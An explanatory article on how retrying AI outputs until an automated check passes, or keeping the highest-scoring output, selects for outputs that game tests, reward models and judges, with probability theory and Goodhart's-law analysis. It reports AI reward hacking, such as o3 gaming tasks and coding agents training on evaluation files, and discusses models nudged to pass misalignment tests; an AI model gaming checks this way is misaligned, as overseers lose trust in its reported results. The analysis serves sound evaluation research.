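# How retrying AI outputs until an automated check passes selects for outputs that game the check

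## Generators, checks and the retry loop

In many AI systems, a generator, usually a language model, produces a candidate output, and an automated check, or verifier, accepts it, rejects it or gives it a score. After a rejection, the generator tries again. The check may be a suite of unit tests for code, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, a reward model (a model trained to predict which outputs people prefer) or a second language model acting as judge. Retrying lets a generator that succeeds only occasionally deliver something nearly every time. But the loop delivers whatever the check accepts, and most checks accept some incorrect outputs. The loop therefore arguably selects for outputs that satisfy the check, whether or not they are correct, even if no part of the system aims to game it.

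### One small task

HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python exercises, includes a task to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. Suppose a model's first version also keeps zero. The tests run the function on a few lists, compare the results with the expected ones and report a failure. The program around the model, which developers call the harness, then prompts the model for another version. The second version passes, so the loop stops and the harness returns that version to the user.

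The second version may still be wrong. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, describe a solution to this same task that converted decimal numbers to integers, so that 2.7 became 2. It passed the benchmark's basic tests, which contained only integers, but failed a fuller set that included decimals. Anyone relying on the basic tests would have received the faulty function with a report that it had passed every test.

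Commercial coding agents run longer versions of the same loop. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes an agent that gathers context, acts, verifies the result and repeats. Asked to fix failing tests, it might run the suite, read the errors, find and edit the source files, and run the suite again. A failed check can lead to a new plan as well as a new draft. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that OpenAI's coding agent Codex also runs on an agent loop. In some products the user writes the stopping rule. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* gives the example of a homepage that must reach 90 on Lighthouse, a tool that scores web pages, within five tries. Each time the agent tries to stop, an evaluator model checks the condition and sends the agent back to work unless it has met the goal or run out of turns.

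The loop can run unattended for a long time. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini reports that 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler over nearly 2,000 sessions. He spent most of his effort on the tests and the environment around the agents. He writes that the check had to be nearly perfect, "otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem".

These products mostly use feedback retries, in which the generator sees the verdict or error message from earlier attempts. An independent retry uses no information from earlier failures. Much of the theory, and the main objection to the argument, concerns independent retries, so results about one kind do not automatically apply to the other.

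### Why a second attempt differs from the first

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws less likely tokens. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) notes that submitting the same prompt twice may produce code that differs only in a variable name or code that uses an entirely different algorithm.

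Attempts can differ even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most likely token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the main cause to the load on the server. Computers round when they add, so the order of the additions affects the result, and that order can change with the number of requests the server processes together. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web development agents, the same model ran 980 tasks twice at temperature zero, and 113 of them passed in one run and failed in the other. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that setting the temperature to zero never reduced the variation between runs and sometimes increased it.

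Jarmak (2026) writes in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that "one run is one draw". Every retry is another draw, which could produce a correct output or a wrong one that the check misses.

### Rates

The base rate is the probability that one attempt at a given task is correct. The true-accept rate is the probability that the check accepts a correct output, and the false-accept rate is the probability that it accepts a wrong one. A check can do well on one of these last two rates and badly on the other. In *AgentProofBench* (2026), a model judging the work of web agents accepted 98.6% of valid outcomes and 31.7% of failed ones, while checks written as programs accepted 77.8% and 3.5%. Papers usually call the false-accept rate the false-positive rate, but some use that name instead for the share of accepted outputs that are wrong.

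Precision, the share of accepted outputs that are correct, depends on both the check and the base rate of correct outputs. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) formally works out the consequences for a policy it calls retry-until-accept.

Over a set of tasks, the pass rate is the share on which the check accepts an output within the allowed number of attempts. Coverage is the share on which at least one attempt is correct, whether or not the check accepts it. For example, a generator might make ten attempts at each of 100 tasks and produce at least one correct output on 80 of them, which gives a coverage of 80%. If the check accepts an output on 90 tasks, the pass rate is 90%. If 75 of those 90 outputs are correct, precision is about 83%, and 15 users receive wrong work that looks finished. Unless someone examines the outputs by other means, the operator sees only the 90% pass rate.

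### Three things called gaming

Writers on this subject use "gaming" for at least three different events. One is a lucky pass, where the generator makes an ordinary mistake and the check happens to miss it, as with the function that turned decimals into integers.

Another is a gap pass, in which an output passes because of a specific, repeatable hole in the check. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports a case from a benchmark that asks agents to rebuild old scientific software. One task was meant to test whether a model could write a numerical solver, but its check never required one. To confirm this, the team copied one submission, renamed one output, left the numerical logic unchanged, and ran the check again. Everything passed, including three comparisons labelled "exact". The three strongest models had written real solvers of 477 to 1,560 lines, but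 their scores gave no evidence of that skill because a submission without a solver could score as well.

A deliberate exploit is an output that the generator produced in order to use the gap. To do this, the generator needs some representation of the check and something that functions as an aim of passing it. The output seldom shows whether it had either. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) reports that coding agents broke a task's data rules, but it describes only the delivered code and makes no claim about intent. The field's vocabulary is generally looser. Stroebl and colleagues write that weak models produce fragile solutions that "exploit the limitations of the unit tests", although their experiment used only repeated sampling.

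There is no sharp line between lucky passes and gap passes. The missing decimals are also a gap, and every function with the same mistake would get through it. The distinction between these passes and deliberate exploits matters more, because the argument is that selection can produce both lucky passes and gap passes without any exploiting. Check-gaming here means passing a check through a gap in it without doing the task, and does not imply intention.

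### The argument and its disputed step

The argument runs as follows.

1. The check accepts some wrong outputs.
2. The generator sometimes produces outputs of that kind.
3. The loop discards the outputs that fail and stops at one that passes.
4. So the effort spent on retrying flows towards passing the check, whether or not the output is right.

Few people dispute the first premise in general, but it has exceptions. Stroebl and colleagues distinguish proof checkers, which accept only valid proofs, from imperfect checks such as unit tests and model judges. The false-accept rate of a particular check has to be measured. The second premise is also empirical, and how strongly it holds depends on the generator. A strong model on an easy task may almost never produce a wrong output that passes. The third premise describes how the loop works.

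The main dispute is over the fourth step. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues against it with a story about two donors. Alice and Bob each want to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French, and each tests candidates by asking them to translate one sentence. Alice stops strangers in the street until one of them can translate it. Bob puts up a poster announcing the test and the prize, and the first passer-by looks up the translation. However many people Alice had to ask, her winner is as likely to speak French as anyone who passes such a test unprepared, while Bob's is no more likely to speak it than any other passer-by. The post concludes that Goodhart's law, the principle that targets make bad measures, does not apply to resampling until a test passes.

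This is right about Alice, and it rules out one reading of the fourth step. With independent retries and a fixed check (one that stays the same however many outputs the loop tries against it), an output accepted on the hundredth attempt at a task is exactly as trustworthy as one accepted on the first. So the conclusion does not follow if "effort flows towards passing" means that each retry makes the next acceptance at that task less reliable. The phrase could still mean that more retries produce more acceptances, including wrong ones, but any stronger claim needs a further mechanism. According to the post itself, real validation differs from Alice's method, since researchers use earlier scores to choose what to try next and usually want the best score they can get.

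### Four routes to more wrong acceptances

With retries, a task that would have ended with "no solution found" after one attempt may end with an accepted output after twenty, and some of those outputs are wrong. The total number of wrong outputs delivered can grow even if precision on each task stays the same. This is harmful partly because a reported failure gives the operator a reason to investigate, which is lost when a wrong output is accepted.

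The mix of tasks also changes as the loop runs. Easy tasks pass and leave the loop after an attempt or two, so the tasks still open after fifty attempts are mostly hard ones, where correct outputs are scarce and a larger share of passes is wrong. On HumanEval, Stroebl and colleagues found that the wrong share of accepted outputs rose with the number of attempts, even though each attempt was sampled independently. Task difficulty was strongly bimodal, with many easy tasks, many hard ones and few in between. Alice's point holds for each individual task, but a late acceptance deserves less trust than an early one if the operator knows only when it came.

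Some loops draw n outputs and keep the one with the highest score, instead of stopping at the first pass. This method, known as best-of-n, favours outputs whose scores are inflated by luck or by a gap in the check. Past some point, a higher score can go with lower true quality, which researchers call overoptimization. In the main study of Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's experiment, agents improved a program that predicts flight delays, in 312 runs. Only ten runs, about 3%, broke the data rules, for instance by training on the labelled evaluation file, but those ten included the seven highest scores. Picking the best of all 312 would therefore have meant picking a run that broke the rules.

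Feedback retries come closest to Bob's poster, because the generator's later attempts depend on what the check revealed about earlier ones. An error message that gives the expected output helps a model find its mistake, but it would help just as much in writing a function that returns the expected output for that one input and does nothing else. Withholding the message, however, makes mistakes harder to fix. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) studied how little feedback from an outside check can still help a coding agent recover, starting from a bare "verification failed", and concluded that extra attempts are an inefficient substitute for telling the agent what is wrong.

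### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked, about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse when policymakers use them for control. Goodhart's law is now usually stated more broadly, as the claim that a measure becomes worse when it is used as a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) develops Garrabrant's earlier division of the law into four varieties, each a different way for a proxy to diverge from its goal.

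In the regressional variety of Goodhart's law, the proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so selecting for a high proxy partly selects for noise. The selected items are still better than average, but not as good as their scores suggest. For example, code that passes its tests is more likely to be correct than code picked at random, but less likely than the passing tests suggest.

The extremal variety appears when selection reaches a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in a reward model's training data, the model will keep favouring length after extra length has stopped helping. The paper studied both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, and presents this variety as the probable cause of most of the eventual fall in true quality.

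Manheim and Garrabrant represent selection as a cut-off in which the selector keeps every state whose measure reaches some threshold. This is enough to produce the regressional and extremal varieties of Goodhart's law, without any intervention in the system or a second agent. A pass/fail check is such a cut-off, which supports the claim that selection alone can yield check-gaming. It also supports Alice, because the threshold of a fixed check stays the same however many attempts are made, whereas in best-of-n the score needed to win tends to rise with every extra draw.

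Causal Goodhart requires someone to act on the proxy, or on something connected with it, in a way that doesn't advance the goal. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a teacher changes students' grades, which improves the measure without teaching the students anything. An operator who deleted failing tests would similarly raise the pass rate without improving the outputs.

In the adversarial variety, which includes deliberate exploits, another agent with different goals causes the collapse, for example by choosing its behaviour with the measure in mind. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) left this variety out of its results because the models it studied were not powerful enough for such strategies. It warned that its scaling laws might break down for models that were. In 2025 the evaluator METR found reward hacking (scoring well in a way the task's designers did not intend)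 in 7 of 164 attempts by OpenAI's o3 on one suite of tasks, a result that Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite. Counting those attempts as successes would have put o3 well beyond expert performance.

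## Probability theory of retrying against a pass/fail check

Suppose a generator makes independent attempts at one task, and a fixed check accepts or rejects each output. The loop stops at the first acceptance or after N attempts. The outcome depends on N, the base rate p, the true-accept rate τ and the false-accept rate f.

### One task

On each attempt, the output is correct and passes with probability a = τp, and is wrong but passes with probability b = f(1 − p). The check therefore accepts the output with probability s = a + b = τp + f(1 − p). With probability 1 − s, the check rejects it and the loop tries again.

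For the loop to deliver a correct output on try k, the first k − 1 attempts must all fail and the next one must be both correct and accepted. That has probability (1 − s)^(k − 1) × a. Adding these terms for every k from 1 to N gives a geometric series, whose sum is

P(correct output accepted) = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

With b in place of a, the same steps give

P(wrong output accepted) = (b/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

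The factor 1 − (1 − s)^N is the probability that at least one output passes within N tries. Because the same factor appears in both lines, correct and wrong acceptances grow with N in a fixed proportion, and precision is a/s for every N.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves the first formula for a slightly different procedure, which draws N outputs at once and submits a random one of those that pass. The proof gives every output a random arrival time, so that choosing at random among the accepted outputs is the same as taking the first accepted one to arrive. Sampling a hundred outputs in parallel therefore has the same chance of success as retrying up to a hundred times. Iyengar calls a/s the precision ceiling because the chance of success rises towards it as N grows but never exceeds it.

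If a generator is right 10% of the time and a check accepts 90% of correct outputs and 10% of wrong ones, each try has a 9% chance of producing an accepted correct output (a = 0.09) and a 9% chance of producing an accepted wrong one (b = 0.09). If the loop allows ten tries, the user's chances of receiving a correct output and of receiving a wrong one are each 43%, and with twenty tries they are each 49%. Half of accepted outputs are correct however many tries are allowed, but the chance of receiving a wrong output rises from 9% with one try to 49% with twenty, because nearly all the runs that would have ended with no solution now end with an accepted output.

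The independence assumption requires only that no draw depend on earlier ones. The result can still hold if a generator produces the same wrong function again and again and a test suite accepts it every time. The assumption fails when something carries over from one attempt to the next, such as an error message or a change to the prompt. Iyengar says the formula leaves out dependence between attempts at the same task, and warns that this dependence may matter most when N is large.

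### What sets the ceiling

The result is easier to read as odds. Among accepted outputs, the odds of correct to wrong are

p/(1 − p) × τ/f

The first factor comes from the generator and the second from the check. The check improves the odds by a factor of τ/f only once, no matter how many outputs it has rejected. So precision can rise only if the generator gets better or the check gets more discriminating.

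If f is zero, as with a sound proof checker, every output that passes is correct. Rejecting some correct outputs then only makes the loop take longer, since, as Stroebl and colleagues point out, the generator can produce more. When f is above zero, those rejections also lower precision. If the check in the example accepted only 45% of correct outputs instead of 90%, precision would fall from 50% to 33%, because the loop would reject more correct outputs and give wrong ones more chances to pass.

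The ceiling also limits how far retries can make up for a weak model. Suppose a weak model is right on 20% of attempts at a task, and its check accepts every correct output and 20% of wrong ones. Its ceiling is about 56%, so a stronger model that is right 60% of the time on a single unchecked attempt will be more accurate however many times the weak model retries. Stroebl and colleagues state more generally that if the strong model's single-attempt accuracy exceeds the weak model's accuracy among outputs that pass, no number of retries will let the weak model match it.

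The ceiling may be hard to notice with few tries. Iyengar shows that false acceptances lower the chance of success by at most N times the average false-accept rate. If f is 0.001, ten tries lose at most one percentage point. A developer who tests a loop with a handful of attempts could reasonably conclude that the check is good enough, and then run the same loop with a thousand.

A wrong result is more likely when a job has many steps. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* considers an agent that must complete n steps in order, retrying each one until the check accepts it. If s is the probability that an attempt passes and b is the probability that it passes but is wrong, each step takes 1/s attempts on average, and an accepted step is wrong with probability q = b/s. If an error in one step also makes the later steps wrong, the whole chain fails with probability 1 − (1 − q)^n. With 99% precision at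 every step, a 100-step chain fails 63% of the time. Retrying doesn't make any single step less reliable, but it keeps the agent going to the end of a long chain when it might otherwise have stopped and reported a failure.

### The case that resampling escapes Goodhart's law

The main objection to the selection argument, the one behind the story of Alice and Bob, is based on the fact that independent retries have a fixed precision. The Alignment Forum post that tells the story is mainly about how to train an aligned AI, one whose aims match what its developers intend. The developers in the post have a list of training ideas, 10% of which would produce an aligned model, and a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail.

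One option is to train against the test by adding a penalty to the training objective whenever the model fails. The post assumes that the test is easy to circumvent, meaning that any misaligned model that fails it has weights very close to those of a misaligned model that passes. Training will then probably nudge a failing model into passing without making it aligned. The developers end up with a model that passes the test and has about a 10% chance of being aligned, the same as without the test. The post presents this as the likely result but not a theorem, because the penalty could change the course of training in other ways.

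The other option is to save the test for the end. The developers pick an idea at random, train a model and test it. If it fails, they throw it away and start again with another random idea. This time the set-up does determine the answer. The starting odds of aligned to misaligned are 10 to 90, and passing the test multiplies them by 90 to 10, which gives even odds. The developers therefore get an aligned model 50% of the time, however many models fail first.

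The formula shows that resampling until an output passes draws from the outputs that would have passed anyway, in their original proportions. Training against the test changes those proportions, so throwing models away and applying a penalty differ in more than speed.

Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of passers-by speak French, and that 95% of French speakers and 1% of everyone else can translate the sentence unprepared. Alice stops about 18 people on average to find one who succeeds, and her winner has an 83% probability of speaking French. Bob's poster lets nearly everybody pass, so f and τ/f are both close to 1, and his winner has only about a 5% probability of speaking French. The same formula applies to both donors. Bob does worse because his poster raised the false-accept rate, which Alice's method does not do.

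The post concedes that a sound procedure can still give a bad result. If only 1% of ideas produce an aligned model, and aligned models are just twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, passing raises the odds of alignment from 1:99 to 2:99, so an accepted model is aligned about 2% of the time. Several weak tests could help if their errors were independent. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* proves that requiring t such tests to accept the same output multiplies the odds by (τ/f)^t. Here τ/f is 2, so using seven tests instead of one would raise the 2% to 56%. In practice, though, tests tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar reports that a third of one model's wrong answers on a set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight model judges.

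A reply on the same forum accepts the mathematics but disputes the advice to keep the test out of training. The odds that a selected model is aligned are the base-rate odds multiplied by the test's power to discriminate, and training against a test can change both. Suppose it raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60% but made the test worthless. The developers would then have a 60% chance of an aligned model, compared with 50% if they had kept the test in reserve. Whether the better base rate outweighs the weaker test depends on the test and on when in training the developers use it. The reply adds that developers with a good test and many retries should use the failures to learn which ideas are bad, instead of drawing blindly from the same list. This would probably be more efficient, but the attempts would no longer be independent, so the guarantee of constant precision would not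 apply.

### Attempts that share a cause

The 50% figure also assumes that the developers know the base rate and that each idea succeeds or fails independently. Real ideas come from people who read the same work and share blind spots, and the ideas all address the same problem, whose difficulty is unknown. A run of failures is therefore evidence that the problem is hard.

Suppose the developers think it equally likely that 19% of their ideas work and that only 1% do. The average is still 10%, and a model accepted on the first try still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But ten failures in a row are almost six times as likely if only 1% of the ideas work, so a model accepted on the eleventh try has only about a 25% chance of being aligned. If the developers are willing to retry without limit, their overall chance of getting an aligned model is 38%.

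In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. A model that passes on the first try still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But a loop without a limit will eventually accept a model whether or not the ideas work, so the final model is aligned only 10% of the time. The eventual pass therefore gives the developers no information about alignment, and Alice does no better than Bob.

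This doesn't contradict the formula. The true base rate and the precision that goes with it are the same on the eleventh attempt as on the first. Only the probability that the developers should assign to each possible base rate changes. The objection is right when a task's difficulty is known, but an operator seldom knows it in advance.

### Tasks of mixed difficulty

Most loops run on many tasks, some much harder than others. In Iyengar's example from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct succeeds on an average of 27% of its attempts per problem. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them at least once. The measured solve rates imply only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

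A simplified example shows how this affects precision. Half of the tasks are easy, with a probability p = 0.5 that any attempt is correct, and half are hard, with p = 0.01. The check accepts every correct output and 5% of wrong ones. An accepted output is correct 95% of the time on easy tasks and 17% of the time on hard ones, whichever attempt it came from. The results below pool both groups and are given as shares of all tasks. Net value is the number of correct acceptances minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the number of tasks.

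| Tries allowed | Pass rate | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Precision | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.2% | 25.5% | 3.7% | 87% | 0.22 |
| 4 | 58.3% | 47.0% | 11.3% | 81% | 0.36 |
| 10 | 72.9% | 51.4% | 21.5% | 71% | 0.30 |
| 100 | 99.9% | 56.0% | 43.9% | 56% | 0.12 |

Between ten tries and a hundred, the pass rate rises by 27 points, but correct acceptances account for less than 5 of them. An operator who sees only the pass rate would wrongly think that a hundred tries had nearly solved the benchmark. By the tenth try, the loop has accepted an output on nearly every easy task. Almost all later tries go to hard tasks, where each try is about five times as likely to produce a wrong output that passes as a correct one.

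Accuracy falls more steeply when accepted outputs are grouped by the attempt on which they passed. An output accepted on the first try is right 87% of the time, on the third try 71%, on the fifth 45% and on the eleventh about 18%. After that the figure barely changes, because nearly all the remaining tasks are hard and it cannot fall below 17%, the accuracy of accepted outputs on hard tasks. Stroebl and colleagues observed a similar rise in wrong acceptances on HumanEval.

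Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, prove a general version. They study a training method that samples up to N solutions to each mathematics problem and uses solutions that pass a check as good examples. They assume that the check accepts every correct solution and has the same false-accept rate on every problem. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that an accepted solution is wrong is then

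(1 − p)f / (p + (1 − p)f)

This is b/s with τ set to 1, and, as Rao and colleagues note, it does not contain N. The number of attempts still matters because it is evidence about p. They start by treating every value of p as equally likely, then update on the first acceptance coming on attempt N. A longer run of failures shifts more weight to low values of p, where an accepted solution is more likely to be wrong. So the expected probability of a wrong acceptance always rises with N.

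Under their assumptions, the odds that the accepted solution is wrong are fN to 1. With f = 0.05, a solution accepted on the first attempt is wrong about 5% of the time, one accepted on the tenth a third of the time, and one accepted on the twentieth half the time. As N grows, the probability of error approaches 100%, and Rao and colleagues conclude that the solutions gained by very deep sampling are almost entirely spurious. That conclusion holds only if some problems are practically impossible for the generator. If no task has p below 0.01, as in the two-group example, solutions accepted late are still right about 17% of the time.

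They also tested the prediction on real solutions. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, produced up to eight solutions to each problem, and a program accepted those whose final answer matched the reference. Such a program will also accept a lucky guess with faulty reasoning. Three mathematics PhDs reviewed 100 accepted solutions from each of three groups of problems, without knowing which group a solution came from. Where the model had produced both a passing and a failing solution within two attempts, 28% of the accepted solutions were wrong. The share was 35% where this took three or four attempts and 49% where it took five to eight. Two language models that reviewed larger samples found far fewer errors, but their figures also rose from the first group to the third.

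Both the proof and the two-group example assume that the check passes wrong outputs at the same rate on every task, and this assumption matters. Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks have almost worthless tests, with p = 0.01 and f = 0.9, and the other half have perfect tests, with p = 0.2 and f = 0. If τ is 1 throughout, only 19% of first-try acceptances are right, compared with 65% on the second try and 94% on the third. Later acceptances are more reliable here because the bad tests usually pass a wrong output on the first try, so few of the badly tested tasks are still being retried.

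Real checks vary from task to task. Iyengar found that public tests for programming-contest problems accepted no wrong programs on most tasks but a great many on a few, and that a model judging software patches was more lenient on easy issues. Whether precision falls as the number of attempts rises is therefore an empirical question. It will fall if the tasks that stay in the loop longest are mainly those the generator cannot do, but it may rise if the tasks with the worst checks leave the loop first.

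### When another try stops paying

Retrying has a cost even if computation is free, because some of the extra acceptances are wrong. Suppose a correct acceptance is worth 1 and a wrong one costs c. On a single task with a known base rate, the expected net value after N tries is

((a − cb)/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The sign of this expression doesn't depend on N. If computation is free and the difficulty is known, the loop should therefore run only when a is greater than cb. In that case every further try adds value, so the loop should continue until something passes, however many tries that takes.

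Limiting retries makes sense when the operator doesn't know which tasks are hard. The next try is worth making only if an output accepted on that try would be right with probability greater than c/(1 + c). If a wrong acceptance does as much harm as a correct one does good, c = 1 and the threshold is 50%. In the two-group example, an output accepted on the fourth try is right 59% of the time and one accepted on the fifth is right 45% of the time, so the best limit is four tries. Net value peaks at 0.36 with that limit, and allowing a hundred tries gives a lower net value than allowing only one.

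The best limit on attempts falls quickly as errors become more harmful. If a wrong acceptance does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the threshold is 80%, and the loop should stop after two tries. At eight times, the threshold is 89%, which is higher than the precision of even a first attempt, so the operator would do better not to use the system on these tasks. Stroebl and colleagues applied the same kind of accounting to samples of real code and also found that the best number of attempts was finite and often very small. A benchmark that reports only solved tasks doesn't penalize wrong outputs, so more tries always look better on it.

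### Which selection claim survives

On a task of known difficulty, an accepted output is equally likely to be correct however many independent retries it took to pass a fixed check. As long as τ is greater than f, it is also more likely to be correct than a random output from the same generator, so selection does what its users want.

A retry loop delivers only outputs that pass the check, so every wrong output it delivers contains a mistake the check did not detect. This is also true of a single checked attempt, but retrying delivers more of these wrong outputs. When the tasks left in the loop are mostly beyond the generator's ability, retrying also lowers the share of all delivered outputs that are correct.

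Acceptances on a given task become less reliable as the loop continues only if something changes between attempts, such as the score an output has to beat.

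## Probability theory of keeping the highest-scoring output

In best-of-n, the score an output has to beat tends to rise with every draw. The method always returns an output, so its precision is the probability that this output is correct, called accuracy below.

A pass/fail check has one threshold, so it has one ratio of true to false acceptances, τ/f, whereas the ratio for a score varies along its scale. The number of draws, n, determines which part of the scale matters. The highest-scoring output of ten draws typically comes from about the top tenth of the generator's outputs by score, and that of a thousand draws from about the top thousandth. A reward model that ranks most pairs of outputs correctly can still be wrong about that top thousandth, and its average precision would not reveal this.

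### The optimizer's curse

Even if a score is unbiased, meaning that its errors average zero for every output, the true quality of the highest-scoring output will on average be lower than its score. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that compares the winner, meaning the highest-scoring option, with the option that is truly best. The winner's score is at least as high as the best option's, and its true value is no higher. The winner's score minus its true value is therefore at least as large as the same difference for the best option. This difference averages zero for the best option, so it averages zero or more for the winner.

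The effect is largest when the options are equally good. If their scores have independent, normally distributed errors, the winner of three is overestimated by 0.85 standard deviations of the error on average, the winner of ten by 1.54, and the winner of a thousand by 3.24. The effect shrinks when the options really differ, because the best one then tends to win because of its true value. Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to their original paper gives figures for three options. When the true values lie one standard deviation apart, the overestimate is 0.54 standard deviations and the best option wins 73% of the time. At two standard deviations, the figures are 0.21 and 92%. Shared errors also weaken the effect. If a judge overrates every answer to a task by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change, so selection cannot increase that overestimate.

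An overestimated output can still be a good choice. Suppose an output's score is the sum of its true quality and an error, which are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An output with score u then has an expected quality of u/2. On average, the best of ten outputs scores 2.18 and has a true quality of 1.09, while the best of a thousand scores 4.58 and has a true quality of 2.29. Increasing the number of draws from ten to a thousand therefore more than doubles both the overestimate and the true quality. This kind of overestimation is the regressional variety of Goodhart's law, and by itself it never makes extra draws harmful.

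### Measuring selection pressure

Researchers usually measure how strongly best-of-n selects by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from single sampling, which describes how far one probability distribution is from another. To calculate it, they divide each output's probability under best-of-n by its probability under single sampling, take the logarithm, and average the result over the best-of-n distribution.

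For best-of-n the calculation is short. Give each output a rank u, the share of the generator's outputs that score lower. A single draw has a rank spread evenly between 0 and 1. The winner of n draws has rank density n × u^(n − 1), because the other n − 1 draws must all rank below it. The average of log u over winners is −1/n, so

KL = log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

With natural logarithms, this is 1.40 for n = 10 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. Selection pressure therefore grows slowly but without limit as n increases.

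A retry loop with a fixed pass/fail check instead multiplies the probability of every passing output by 1/s, where s is the probability that an attempt passes. Its accepted outputs therefore have a KL divergence of log(1/s), however many attempts they took. In the earlier example, where 18% of attempts passed, the divergence is 1.71. Best-of-n reaches that divergence at 14 draws and exceeds it with more.

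The formula is exact if scores vary continuously and never tie. For language models, which have a finite set of possible outputs, *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that it is an upper bound. In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) note that this proof requires every output to have a different score, that later work relaxed this condition, and that the bound is tight in some cases. The bound can also be very loose. If a generator has only two equally likely outputs, the true value can never exceed log 2, or 0.69, even when the formula gives 5.91.

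KL divergence also doesn't depend on how good the score is. At the same n, an excellent reward model and a random number generator produce the same KL divergence. It is useful as a horizontal axis, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* plots measured true quality against it.

### Competition in the upper tails

Whether more draws help depends on which outputs get the very highest scores. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) treats best-of-n as a contest between correct and wrong outputs. If each draw is correct with probability p, about np of n draws are correct and about n(1 − p) are wrong. Best-of-n succeeds if the highest-scoring correct output scores above the highest-scoring wrong one.

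Going from one draw to two improves accuracy if a random correct output outscores a random wrong one more than half the time. With very many draws, only the upper tails of the two score distributions matter, and the highest-scoring output probably comes from the group with the heavier tail. Because these two conditions are separate, accuracy can rise throughout, fall throughout, fall and then recover, or rise and then fall as the number of draws grows. Yano and colleagues call the last pattern reward hacking, although it requires only that the generator sample independently.

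Suppose scores are normally distributed, with mean μc and standard deviation σc for correct outputs, and μw and σw for wrong ones. The means determine how accuracy changes over the first few samples, and the standard deviations determine how it changes once there are many. If μc > μw but σw > σc, correct outputs score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, so accuracy rises and then falls. If the standard deviations are equal and μc > μw, accuracy approaches 100%, but much more slowly than coverage does.

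Suppose that half of a generator's outputs are correct, with scores that average 1 and have a standard deviation of 1. Scores of wrong outputs average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1.3. Calculating the accuracy of best-of-n exactly gives these figures:

| Draws (n) | 1 | 2 | 15 | 100 | 260 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 61% | 71% | 68% | 64% | 57% | 43% |

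An output with a score near 2.5 is 2.7 times as likely to be correct as wrong, the best odds at any score. The odds are even at 4.65, and above that outputs are more likely to be wrong than correct. The highest-scoring of 15 draws typically scores about 2.5, and the highest-scoring of 10,000 about 4.9. Every draw has the same chance of being correct before it is scored, so the decline comes entirely from keeping the one with the highest score.

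Yano and colleagues derive a rough scale for the turnover. The highest of many draws from a normal distribution lies near μ + σ√(2 log n). Setting this value equal for the two groups gives

n* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²))

In the example, n* is exp(1/0.18), or about 260. They describe n* as the point where, to a first approximation, the best wrong score catches up with the best correct one, not as the exact peak of accuracy, and report that it agreed well with the best n in their simulations. Here, however, accuracy peaks near 15 draws and drops back to 50% only between 3,000 and 4,000, so 260 marks neither point. The formula is also very sensitive to the spread. If the standard deviation of wrong outputs were 1.1 instead of 1.3, n* would be about 5 × 10²¹, too many draws for anyone to observe the decline in practice.

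Real reward models often meet the condition for a rise and fall. Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 problem-generator pairs, using problems from mathematics and programming benchmarks. They give detailed statistics for six reward models on three sets of responses. Correct answers had the higher mean score in all 18 combinations, and wrong answers had the larger variance in 16. On individual problems, both patterns held together in about 71% of cases.

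That 71% is the share of cases where accuracy would eventually fall if scores were normally distributed, and often they are not. For one reward model, a normal curve passed a goodness-of-fit test on only 23% of the score distributions for wrong answers. Accuracy may also start to fall only when n is far too large to be practical. With one 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork series, accuracy over all problems rose from 33% at 32 draws to 39% at 8,192, and was still rising at the largest budgets. An operator who looked only at that average would miss the decline on the problems that Yano and colleagues classed as reward hacking, where accuracy fell from 16% to 5% over the same range.

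### One curve fixes accuracy

The normal distribution is convenient but not essential. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that, on a single task, the accuracy of best-of-n depends only on the base rate and the score's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. This curve plots the true-accept rate τ against the false-accept rate f for every possible threshold on the score. A threshold that accepts everything is at the top right corner, and very strict thresholds are near the bottom left.

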